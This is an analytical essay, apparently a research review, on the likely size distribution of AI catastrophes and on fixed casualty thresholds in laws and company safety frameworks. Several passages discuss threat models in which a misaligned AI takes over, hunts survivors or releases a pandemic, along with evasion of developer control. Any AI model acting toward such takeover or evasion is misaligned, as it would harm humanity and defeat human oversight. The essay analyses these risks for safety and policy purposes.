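We can infer little about deaths from a tail measured in money or affected companies. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and cost the United States tens of billions of dollars, but killed few people, if any. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost perhaps a few times as much and killed almost 3,000. Nobody has a reliable rate for converting such measures into deaths, and a rate that held for small incidents might fail for large ones. Cyber attacks can't kill directly the way a pathogen can, so the tail of their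 losses may be a poor guide to the AI disasters that people fear most.

### Rare behaviour in language models

Other researchers study the models themselves, where data are plentiful. A company may test a model on thousands of requests and then release it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues, addresses this gap. For each test request, the researchers estimated the probability of a harmful response, such as help synthesizing a dangerous chemical. They then used extreme value theory to predict how the highest of these probabilities would grow with the number of requests. The forecasts were generally accurate for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

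The extrapolation succeeded, which was possible because the researchers could run more requests and check their forecasts. But they forecast how likely a model is to misbehave, not how much harm would follow.

*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) comes closer to measuring severity. It graded the errors of 21 openly available language models and compared how well several curves fit each model's grades. A pure power law was never the best fit. A stretched exponential, which can fall more slowly than an ordinary exponential but eventually falls faster than any power law, fit best for 13 models. An ordinary exponential fit best for four, and a power law cut off at the top fit best for the other four. But the scale has only eight positive grades, so it cannot show how the tail behaves beyond the highest one.

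An error's severity on such a scale also differs from the harm it does in the world. Correct instructions for making a nerve agent might score as no error, yet they could kill nobody or thousands, depending on who asked for them, what materials that person can get, and whether anyone intervenes in time.

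## Whether AI catastrophes would come in all sizes

We have no record of large AI disasters, so we can only judge how their sizes would be distributed by considering how they would unfold. If AI mainly makes existing hazards worse, its harms should come in as many sizes as those hazards do. But if the worst danger is a hostile AI system that either fails early or wins outright, there could be a gap between small disasters and human extinction.

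### Old hazards made worse

Many of the AI disasters people fear are wars, epidemics or infrastructure failures in which AI plays some part. In May and June 2026, AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) answered a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* about events that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. They most often expected AI to cause such an event through errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, and next most often through military systems.

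AI could make a hazard much worse without changing the shape of its tail. Suppose AI multiplies the death toll of every war by k. Wherever the power law holds,

P(kS > s) = P(S > s/k) = k^α · P(S > s)

With Clauset's exponent of 0.53 for wars between states, doubling every death toll would make wars above any given size 44 per cent more common without changing the exponent. The calculation fails if AI changes who can survive. For example, a pathogen designed to overcome natural immunity might kill people who would survive an ordinary epidemic.

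Harms from AI could also combine. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes harms that make one another worse, mostly by weakening society's ability to respond. Cyberattacks could leak the designs of dangerous weapons, unemployment could cause unrest that weakens governments, and disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what to do. At its peaks, Covid left Britain with little medical or administrative capacity for anything else. If each failure multiplies the damage by an unpredictable amount, the final tolls should vary smoothly over a wide range, much as they do when wars escalate.

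The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasting a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden AI takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse. In her scenario for 2040, AI has filled public debate with fakes, hackers have used household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

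Both accounts describe how one catastrophe could build up over time, but that doesn't show that catastrophes would come in all sizes. Kasirzadeh compares the final transition to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure. If societies either absorb their shocks or collapse completely, gradual causes could still produce a gap between small and enormous death tolls. The interactions Bales describes fit a continuum better, but he aims only to show that such a crisis is plausible enough to study, and he doesn't estimate how often one would stop at each size.

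### Why there might be a gap

A hostile AI system could hunt for scattered survivors, which a virus cannot do. An AI system that had killed most of humanity would already have beaten armies and governments, so the people left would be far weaker than those it had defeated. *But why would the AI kill us?* asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" Survivors might fight back or build a rival AI, so the system would also have a reason to kill them.

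On this view, weaker systems would fail before they killed many people, because engineers would shut them down or police and armies would stop them. Defences can also hold until they fail all at once, as when a hospital copes with a growing epidemic until it runs out of beds. Death tolls would then be either fairly small or close to 8 billion.

According to Hadshar's summary, some participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, argued that the logistics of killing everyone would be extremely difficult. They also argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI system might gain too little from killing them to justify the effort. Other participants answered that an AI system might need to succeed only once, or might make the whole planet uninhabitable while pursuing some other goal.

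The case for a gap is strongest for an AI system far more powerful than all human defences combined. A system only slightly stronger than its opponents might win a long and bloody war, or lose one after killing a billion people. The case therefore depends on capability rising quickly through the range in which a system could do enormous damage but not win.

### Survivors, rivals and failed attempts

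Taking over the world and killing everyone in it are also separate steps. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if misaligned AI systems did seize effectively all power, there would be about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases, about 35 per cent of people would die on average. That makes the expected loss about half of humanity. (The author calls these "pretty low-effort notes", and the numbers are guesses.)

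Most of the extinction risk in this estimate comes from industrial expansion. AI systems building as many factories and power stations as possible could boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere, killing people as a side effect. But keeping humans alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so even a very slight preference for human survival might be enough for them to do it. The notes put the chance of at least that much preference at perhaps 85 per cent, but a reader who accepted much of the reasoning could not go above 10 to 15 per cent.

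This disagreement affects the gap more than any statistical detail does. If the reader is right, AI systems that take over will usually have no reason to spare anyone, and most takeovers will end in extinction. If the higher figure is right, many takeovers will leave survivors. Even then, a slight preference for sparing people would not prevent deaths during the takeover, when killing people might help the AI systems win.

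Failed attempts could also produce intermediate death tolls. A rogue AI system might release a pandemic to weaken its opponents and still lose. Redwood Research points out that the more rogue systems there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from mass killing. But rivalry could also make extinction more likely, since systems racing each other to expand might be unable to spare even the small effort needed to keep humans alive.

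Some existential catastrophes would kill few people. Two of the three routes to disaster that Bales describes are extreme concentration of power and a gradual loss of human control to competing AI systems, and neither requires mass killing. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looked for precedents in the effects of humans on other species, the power of governments and companies, and earlier inventions. These comparisons gave starting estimates of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 for extinction caused by superhuman AI by 2070, and between 5 and 60 per cent for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that AI could take control of a large share of those resources without killing everyone.

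### A smooth tail with a lump at the top

Both arguments could be right about different disasters. A *mixture model* allows for this by supposing that most AI disasters follow a smooth curve, while a small fraction q follow a separate distribution concentrated near the death of everyone:

P(S > s) = (1 − q) · G(s) + q · L(s)

Here G is the survival function of the ordinary disasters and L is the survival function of the lump. L stays at 1 until s is close to the world's population. Perrier's lookalike model also mixes two distributions, but its second is a heavy tail spread over many sizes.

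The table shows how much the lump matters. It gives the chances per disaster, assuming that ordinary AI disasters kill at least 1,000 people and have a tail exponent of 0.62, the estimate for epidemics. Extinction means fewer than 5,000 survivors out of 8 billion people. For ordinary disasters, the table uses both Hanson's hard cutoff, where a strong enough disaster kills everyone, and his soft cutoff, where survivors get harder to kill as fewer remain.

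| Share of disasters in the lump, q | More than a million die | Extinction, hard cutoff | Extinction, soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 72 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 134 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 72 | 1 in 6,600 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 68 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 42 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 100 |

A lump with a probability of 1 in 1,000 hardly changes how often a disaster kills more than a million people, but it multiplies the chance of extinction by 20 under the hard cutoff and by about 134,000 under the soft one. With the lump included, the chance of extinction is nearly the same under either cutoff. The lump also adds 8 million expected deaths per disaster, about seven times what the smooth curve contributes even with the hard cutoff.

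The smooth curve would still produce disasters of every size, so there would be no literal gap. But with 1 in 1,000 disasters in the lump and the hard cutoff, about half of the disasters that killed more than 70 million people would kill everyone. Ordinary data would be unlikely to reveal this. There would be a 74 per cent chance that none of the first 300 AI disasters came from the lump, and if one did, nobody would survive to study the data.

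An estimate of extinction risk from AI therefore depends mostly on q, which data on smaller accidents do not measure. Freitas-Groff extrapolated from critical AI incidents to one that kills 8 billion people, but labelled the result "tenuous and poor fit".

### Dragon kings

Researchers have studied similar lumps in other fields. Didier Sornette introduced the term *dragon king* in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) for an extreme event larger than the curve fitted to the other events would predict. "King" refers to monarchs who are far richer than the distribution of their subjects' wealth would suggest, and "dragon" to a different kind of animal. Sornette and Ouillon explain in *Dragon-kings* (2012) that these events come from mechanisms that are not fully active in the smaller ones.

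The idea came from stock markets. Extreme falls from a market's peak to its trough are 10 to 100 times more frequent than the distribution of ordinary falls predicts, according to *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024).

The mechanism is easier to see in a model Sornette and Ouillon describe, in which springs connect blocks that slide over a rough surface. When one block slips, it pulls on its neighbours and may make them slip too. If the springs are weak, the slips come in many sizes. If they are very stiff, the blocks tend to move together, so slips of the whole system happen far more often than a power law fitted to the smaller slips would predict. The sizes of epileptic seizures in rats changed in a similar way. They followed a power law at a low dose of a drug that causes convulsions, but at the highest dose the rats could tolerate, a group of very large seizures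 also appeared.

An AI disaster might have a comparable mechanism if many copies of one model, which share weaknesses and goals, acted together. Records of single copies failing would then be poor evidence of how often all the copies would fail at once. This is only an analogy, and nobody has shown that AI systems behave like the blocks or the rats.

Dragon kings are also hard to distinguish from ordinary large events, as *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) notes, and Sornette warned in 2009 that no single method for identifying them works for every system. The best evidence for a dragon king is therefore an independently observed mechanism. Researchers who understood the mechanism might also see the event coming, whereas they usually can't predict the final size of an event from an ordinary power law while it is still small.

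### Sudden failures with a smooth spread of damage

A sudden mechanism does not have to leave a gap in the range of catastrophe sizes. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models an AI system that is safe until some quantity passes a critical value. The quantity might be the computing power used to train the system, its degree of autonomy or the intensity of attacks on it. Past the threshold, the safe state disappears and the system moves to a harmful one. Because the quantity fluctuates, chance determines both whether the system crosses the threshold and how much damage follows.

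Let x be the distance past the threshold. In one version of the model, the damage is greatest just past the threshold. Suppose a crossing kills 1,000/x people and x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The toll exceeds s when x is smaller than 1,000/s, so for any s above 1,000

P(S > s | threshold crossed) = 1,000/s

This is a power law with α = 1. The system changes suddenly from safe to deadly, yet no death toll above 1,000 stands out. More generally, if deaths are proportional to 1/x^r and x can be small, the tail exponent is 1/r, almost regardless of how x fluctuates.

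In the other version, damage starts near zero and grows with x, as in Perrier's worked example. The harmful state there grows with the square root of x, so if damage is the square of that state, it is proportional to x. The damage then has a heavy tail only if x has one. If x follows an exponential distribution, for example, so does the damage.

Perrier combines these two versions in a single theorem, though they behave differently, and concludes that limiting the chance of a crossing is effectively the same as limiting the chance of extreme damage. The chance of a crossing is a safe upper limit on the chance of extreme damage, but it can be far too high. In the example with 1,000/x deaths, a crossing is 1,000 times as likely as a disaster that kills more than a million people.

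The model shows that sudden failures can produce a continuous range of damage, but not that AI failures would. If every crossing of the threshold killed at least a billion people, there would be a gap below a billion even if death tolls varied smoothly above it. Perrier doesn't specify the critical quantity, so nobody can yet measure how close a real system is to its threshold.

### What forecasters expect

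Forecasts give indirect evidence about how often an enormous AI disaster would be total. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 tournament that produced the best set for this purpose. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent months trying to persuade one another and mostly failed. They estimated the chance that each hazard would kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and the chance that it would reduce the population below 5,000. The table uses the medians that Hadshar reports for the period up to 2100.

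| Hazard and forecasters | More than 10% die | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens, superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

The last column divides one median by another, so it only approximates what a typical forecaster believed, but the differences are large. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, was about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to kill nearly everyone. They also put the share of catastrophes that would kill nearly everyone about seven times higher for engineered pathogens than for natural ones, as one would expect if deliberate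 design makes survival harder.

With Clauset's war exponent of 0.53, 30 per cent of catastrophes above this threshold would end in extinction under the hard cutoff, compared with 1 in 6,200 under the soft cutoff. The AI forecasts are close to the hard-cutoff figure, and the nuclear and engineered-disease forecasts fall between the two. A hard cutoff would exactly reproduce the superforecasters' share for AI with an exponent of 0.75, and the experts' share with 0.60. A soft cutoff with extra probability added at the top of the range would also reproduce them, so two points on the curve are not enough to tell which mechanism the forecasters had in mind, if they had one.

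The forecasts are evidence against a strict gap, because both groups expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors. If an AI system able to kill a tenth of humanity nearly always went on to kill everyone, the share of catastrophes ending in extinction would be close to 100 per cent. Among the superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, the forecast share was only 5 per cent.

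These estimates are four years old, and AI has since advanced faster than most participants expected. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and AI experts 8.6 per cent, to the gold-medal performance that AI achieved at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Accuracy on such short-term questions did not correlate with views on long-term risk, so the results do not show which group to trust about extinction. But the superforecasters' share for AI rises from 1 per cent by 2030 to 4 per cent by 2050 and 18 per cent by 2100. If that is because they expected later systems to be more capable of killing everyone, faster progress should raise the share for earlier dates.

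The 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute gives newer forecasts at two lower severities. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of an AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median forecast for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity by then was 1 per cent if AI progress is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid. Some respondents thought that smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one that large occurred.

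These numbers imply an extremely heavy tail. If the events are independent, a 62 per cent chance of at least one corresponds to an average of 0.97 events, while chances of 1 and 5 per cent correspond to about 0.01 and 0.05. Going from 50 deaths to 800 million multiplies severity by 16 million, so the implied exponent is about 0.28 with slow progress and 0.18 with rapid progress. An exponent of 0.53 would give a catastrophe by 2050 a chance of only about 0.015 per cent. The experts may expect extra probability near the top of the severity range, or a tail heavier than that of war. Many of the smaller events might qualify through financial damage alone, which would make the exponent for deaths even lower.

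Another possibility is that people are bad at estimating very small probabilities. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to a survey of the public in which asking about extinction in odds instead of percentages lowered the answers by a factor of a million. Experts are probably less affected by the format, but even a much smaller effect could account for the implied exponents.

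The survey by Saeri and colleagues has more levels of severity, but it also can't show whether AI catastrophes would come in all sizes. Its experts put substantial probability on both the middle and the top of the scale. That could reflect a continuum, or it could result from averaging the answers of some experts who expected only moderate harm and others who expected extinction. The top level also runs from a million deaths to the end of humanity, so an expert who thought every disaster above a million deaths would kill everyone could give the same answers as one who thought almost none would.

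## Fixed casualty thresholds in definitions, laws and company frameworks

Saeri and colleagues set the threshold for "catastrophic" harm at a million deaths. Lawmakers, AI companies and other scholars have chosen very different numbers. California's threshold is 51 people killed or seriously injured. Grey and Segerie's is about 800 million people affected, roughly 16 million times as many. Death tolls show no break anywhere in the well-recorded range, so none of these numbers comes from the data.

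### The numbers in use

California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, has one of the lowest thresholds. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, or evading its developer's control (summarised in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). A train crash caused by an ordinary fault in an AI signalling system might therefore not count, however many people died.

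New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) shortens this to "100+ deaths or $1B in damages". Lawmakers amended the act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses California's term, "catastrophic risk", according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

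OpenAI has two thresholds. For legal compliance, its *Frontier Governance Framework* uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. The company's own policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers "severe harm", which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without a numerical threshold. It gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and leaves legal thresholds to separate documents. But in a proposal for legislation, Anthropic (2026) recommends a definition in line with California's.

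The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to set and justify their own measurable thresholds of acceptable risk for each danger, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve policies, including Google DeepMind's. Such policies rely on capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, rather than on how many people it has harmed.

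Scholars set much higher thresholds. In the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković wrote that a disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion is too small to be a global catastrophe, while one that kills 10 million or costs $10 trillion is large enough. They deliberately left the cases in between vague. Grey and Segerie's definition sets the threshold at a tenth of humanity, but it counts everyone affected, not only those killed, so mass unemployment could qualify.

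| Text | People | Money | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Deaths and serious injuries in one incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 version | 100 or more | $1 billion | Deaths and serious injuries |
| OpenAI's legal compliance document | More than 50 | $1 billion | Deaths in one incident |
| OpenAI's own policy | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Deaths and grave injuries |
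| Bostrom and Ćirković | Somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million | Somewhere between $10 billion and $10 trillion | Deaths |
| Grey and Segerie | About 800 million | None | People affected |
| Anthropic's own policy, version 3.1 | No number | None | Existential threats, destabilised global systems |
| EU code of practice | Set by each developer | Set by each developer | Set by each developer |

The numbers in the second column span about seven powers of ten. Even among the definitions that count only deaths, the highest possible threshold is 200,000 times the lowest.

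Few of these numbers come with a reason. SB 53's definition includes no reason for choosing 50. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention "commensurate with their magnitude", which explains why the number is high but not why it is thousands rather than tens of thousands. Bostrom and Ćirković relied on examples, placing a major earthquake below their range and an influenza pandemic at the top of it. Grey and Segerie describe catastrophes as disasters from which humanity can eventually recover, but they don't say why a disaster must reach a tenth of humanity to qualify. One of their examples is the 1918 influenza pandemic, which they say killed 50 to 100 million people. That was roughly 3 to 6 per cent of the people then alive, so the pandemic meets their threshold only if survivors who fell ill also count.

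The money thresholds show how loosely people chose these figures. Dividing dollars by casualties gives about $20 million per casualty for California's threshold, $10 million for New York's original one, $1 million for both ends of Bostrom and Ćirković's range and somewhere around $100 million for OpenAI's policy. These ratios differ by about a hundredfold, so people more likely picked round numbers than tried to make the money and casualty thresholds equally bad.

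### What "arbitrary" can mean

People who call a threshold arbitrary may mean one of three things. A threshold is *adjustable* if a somewhat different number would have worked as well, *unmarked* if nothing in the world changes at that number, and *pointless* if there is no reason to have a threshold at all. Someone who wants to abolish thresholds has to show that they are pointless, but a smooth distribution of recorded death tolls is at most evidence that they are adjustable and unmarked.

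All the numbers in the table could have been set differently. California and New York originally chose thresholds of 50 and 100 casualties for nearly the same purpose, and nobody has shown that either works better. A tenth of humanity is a convenient fraction, but a twelfth would also have worked.

The thresholds of 50 and 100 also clearly don't mark a natural line, because the 51st victim of an accident loses no more than the 50th. OpenAI's "thousands" is too vague to single out a particular victim, but there is no natural line anywhere in that range either. Bostrom and Ćirković never say that a particular death makes the difference. As a result, their definition leaves a disaster that kills 100,000 people unclassified.

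A threshold of a tenth of humanity is easier to justify, since a society's ability to recover might depend on what share of its people survive. But nobody has shown that recovery becomes abruptly harder at a tenth, and Europe recovered from losing about a third of its population to the Black Death. The $50 billion threshold for insuring AI catastrophes would be close to a real change if Trout and colleagues are right that private money runs out somewhere near it, though nobody knows exactly where.

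Capability thresholds may also correspond to a real change. OpenAI calls a capability "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Whether a capability does this is a factual question, but in practice the change may be gradual. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, which in effect added a lower threshold that was easier to check.

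Leaving out the number does not settle where to draw the line. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's framework gives no number, but people can still disagree about when global systems are fundamentally destabilised. Under the EU code, companies face the same problem when they have to justify their own thresholds.

### One more death

The oldest argument against lines of this kind is the *sorites*, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so there are no heaps. The argument applies to deaths as follows.

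1. One death is not a catastrophe.
2. If N deaths are not a catastrophe, neither are N + 1.
3. So 8 billion deaths are not a catastrophe.

The conclusion is absurd, so something must be wrong with the argument. The same reasoning also works in reverse. The death of 8 billion people is a catastrophe, and one fewer death never stops a catastrophe from being one, so a single death is a catastrophe. The two versions cannot both be right, although their steps look equally plausible. Philosophers usually blame the second premise. Some think it is false at one particular number that nobody can discover. Others think each step is very nearly true, and that the tiny errors add up over billions of steps.

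On either view, the sorites shows that the ordinary word "catastrophe" has no boundary that anyone can find, not that small and large disasters are alike. This is a good objection to someone who claims to have discovered that catastrophes begin at 51 casualties. But California's lawmakers stipulated that, for the purposes of one law, the step from 50 to 51 makes the difference, so the second premise is false there. Objections to the law therefore have to be about its effects.

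Even lawyers and policy analysts can easily misstate such a threshold. The statute requires *more than* 50 casualties, but the Future of Privacy Forum's summary has "50 or more", and Davis Wright Tremaine's has "50+ deaths". An accident with exactly 50 victims would meet the threshold in these summaries but not in the law. Hardly anyone outside the company responsible would notice the error, because a difference of one person matters so little.

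### How a threshold distorts

A fixed threshold causes the most obvious distortion in cases close to it. Suppose one AI-assisted attack kills 49 people and another seriously injures 51 but kills nobody. Most people would think the first is worse, but only the second is large enough to count under California's definition, assuming that neither does $1 billion of damage and that nobody else is hurt. After an accident near the threshold, a developer would also have a strong motive to dispute whether the last few injuries were serious, or whether its model had materially contributed to them.

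The phrase "single incident" is also hard to apply. If someone used an AI model to make a nerve agent and killed 30 people in one city, then 30 in another the next day, investigators could reasonably call this one attack with 60 deaths or two with 30 each. Only the first description would cross the threshold. Historians have the same problem when they decide where one war ends and another begins, but no company's legal duties depend on their answer. Scattered harm, such as deaths from a chatbot's bad medical advice, can fall outside the definition altogether, because there might never be a single incident with more than one death.

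OpenAI's policy has a similar gap. The company puts a capability in the group it watches most closely only if the resulting harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The gradual weakening of society that Kasirzadeh describes might not qualify until it was too late to reverse.

Thresholds do the most damage when people use them to compare risks by asking how likely each one is to cross the line. Here are four invented risks:

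| Risk | Expected deaths | Chance of more than 50 deaths | Chance of more than 800 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 deaths, 99% likely | About 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 deaths, 2% likely | 1.2 | 2% | 0 |
| 10 million deaths, 1% likely | 100,000 | 1% | 0 |
| 8 billion deaths, one in a million | 8,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

With the line at 50 deaths, the risk of 60 deaths ranks as twice as important as the risk of 10 million, although its expected harm is about 80,000 times smaller. The 40 nearly certain deaths count for nothing. With the line at 800 million, the 1 per cent chance of 10 million deaths also counts for nothing. Moving the line changes the top priority even though the risks stay the same. Taleb's complaint about forecasts that treat disaster as a yes-or-no event applies here.

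The significance of a fixed threshold also changes as population and prices grow. When the Black Death struck, a tenth of humanity was about 40 million people. An epidemic that killed 40 million today would kill half of 1 per cent. A threshold set as a number of deaths treats the two epidemics alike, while one set as a share of the population makes the modern epidemic look minor, although just as many people die. Which measure is better depends on whether one cares about the victims, which favours a number, or about whether the survivors can rebuild, which favours a share. Money thresholds change faster. At 3 per cent inflation, California's $1 billion threshold will lose half its value in about 23 years, while its threshold of 50 casualties will be unaffected.

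### Why people draw lines anyway

Few people want to abolish speed limits or voting ages, even though the exact numbers could be different. Driving does not suddenly become dangerous at 51 kilometres an hour where the limit is 50, and nobody matures overnight on their eighteenth birthday. Fixed limits are useful because drivers need to know in advance how fast they may drive, and police officers need a rule that doesn't depend on their opinion of each driver. If officials judged each person's maturity case by case, some would judge badly and others would favour their friends.

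The same reasons apply to companies. In the first year of its policy, Anthropic finished a set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The fixed deadline let the company see that it was late and say so in public, even though nobody thinks the danger jumped the day after the deadline. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, which confirms that the three-month figure was adjustable. Under a rule to test models "often enough", it would have had no definite deadline to miss. Anthropic acknowledges this drawback in its current approach, which asks developers for strong arguments that their models are safe instead of setting fixed safety levels. It warns that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

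Lawmakers can make a threshold less abrupt by adding steps. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, but only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death. A fine could rise smoothly with the harm done, but a duty to report either applies or doesn't.

This defence is weaker for casualty thresholds than for speed limits. A driver can read a speedometer, but a developer has no similar way to measure whether its model carries a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, so putting an exact number in the definition doesn't make the duty exact. A developer can check in advance whether it meets SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and some of its duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These thresholds don't follow natural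 boundaries either, and the computing threshold is likely to change over time. Anthropic's legislative proposal sets it ten times lower and notes that the amount of computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

Companies handle the same difficulty by translating harm into capabilities they can test. OpenAI starts from the death or grave injury of thousands of people, asks which capabilities could plausibly lead to that, and tests its models for them. Safeguards are meant to prevent such harm, so they have to be in place before it occurs. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI based that decision on tests of the model's capabilities.

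A trigger also has to stay fixed. Two weeks before that announcement, OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* now that its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). There may be good reasons to revise rules written before such models existed, but a threshold that a company can change as its models approach it is less reassuring to outsiders than one in a statute.

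### Triggering a duty and setting priorities

California's threshold mainly triggers duties. Developers must plan for risks above it and report certain incidents. The threshold doesn't imply that 51 casualties are much worse than 49, or that 51 are as bad as 10 million, so someone who thinks badness rises smoothly with casualties can consistently support the law. To justify a different number, they would need to show that it would produce better reports, fewer accidents or lower costs.

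OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties helps set priorities as well as trigger safeguards, because it is one of five criteria for deciding which capabilities the company tracks most closely. The objection to fixed thresholds is strong here. OpenAI wants attention to be commensurate with magnitude, but a single threshold cannot achieve this, because a danger to 3,000 people and a danger to 3 billion both pass it. The company partly makes up for this by also comparing the severity of risks above the threshold, and that comparison doesn't depend on where the threshold is. For instance, it puts biological tests ahead of chemical ones because biological weapons could do more harm.

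Grey and Segerie's categories are more exposed to this problem, because the two recommend sorting risks by severity partly to help people prioritise limited resources. If a government funded work on catastrophic risks first and took the threshold to be the death of a tenth of humanity, it would put a likely epidemic that would kill 100 million people behind a very unlikely one that would kill 900 million. Anthropic's policy also sets priorities, since the company says the policy covers the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Without a numerical threshold, Anthropic's staff can weigh each case, but it is harder for outsiders to tell whether they have done so consistently.

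A legal threshold can affect companies' priorities even if nobody intended it to rank dangers. Once a law requires companies to study dangers above 50 casualties, their safety teams will probably spend more time on those dangers and less on smaller ones. Still, OpenAI can use 50 deaths for compliance and thousands for its own planning, and Anthropic can recommend California's number for legislation while leaving it out of its own policy. Neither company is inconsistent, because a number that works for a reporting rule may not be a good guide to what matters most.

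A reporting duty needs a threshold, but people can rank two risks by comparing their probabilities and severities without putting either into a category. Anyone who still wants to rank risks by a threshold has to show that the badness of outcomes itself changes at that threshold. Many philosophers have tried to show this for extinction, but nobody has tried for 50 deaths or for the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

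## Whether extinction is a step in how bad an outcome is

Philosophers who think that badness changes sharply at extinction usually start from a comparison in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He takes each to be obviously worse than the one before, and asks whether the gap is greater between peace and the first war or between the two wars. He expected most people to choose the first gap, but he thought the second was "very much greater".

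The popular answer is right if we count only deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, the first gap is 7.92 billion deaths and the second is 80 million. Parfit was thinking of what comes afterwards. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If civilisation's possible history were compressed into a day, everything so far would take less than a second. The second war would end that history, whereas survivors of the first could continue it.

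Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn the happiness that future people would have had. Others care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would mourn achievements that still lie ahead. Both groups need three premises:

1. It is a loss if future people never live, or never achieve what they could have.
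2. The future would be long and good.
3. The surviving 1 per cent would recover.

If these premises hold, the extinction cutoff marks a real change in value even if the frequency claim is true, because the last deaths would also end humanity's future. That change would not appear in records of past disasters, just as the height of a dike does not appear in records of the river beside it.

### How people judge the two gaps

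Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about popular opinion in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced his nuclear war with an unnamed catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99 to 80 per cent to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. They then asked those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, which gap was greater. In the basic version, 213 British participants gave that ranking, and 50 of them chose the gap between 80 per cent dying and everyone dying.

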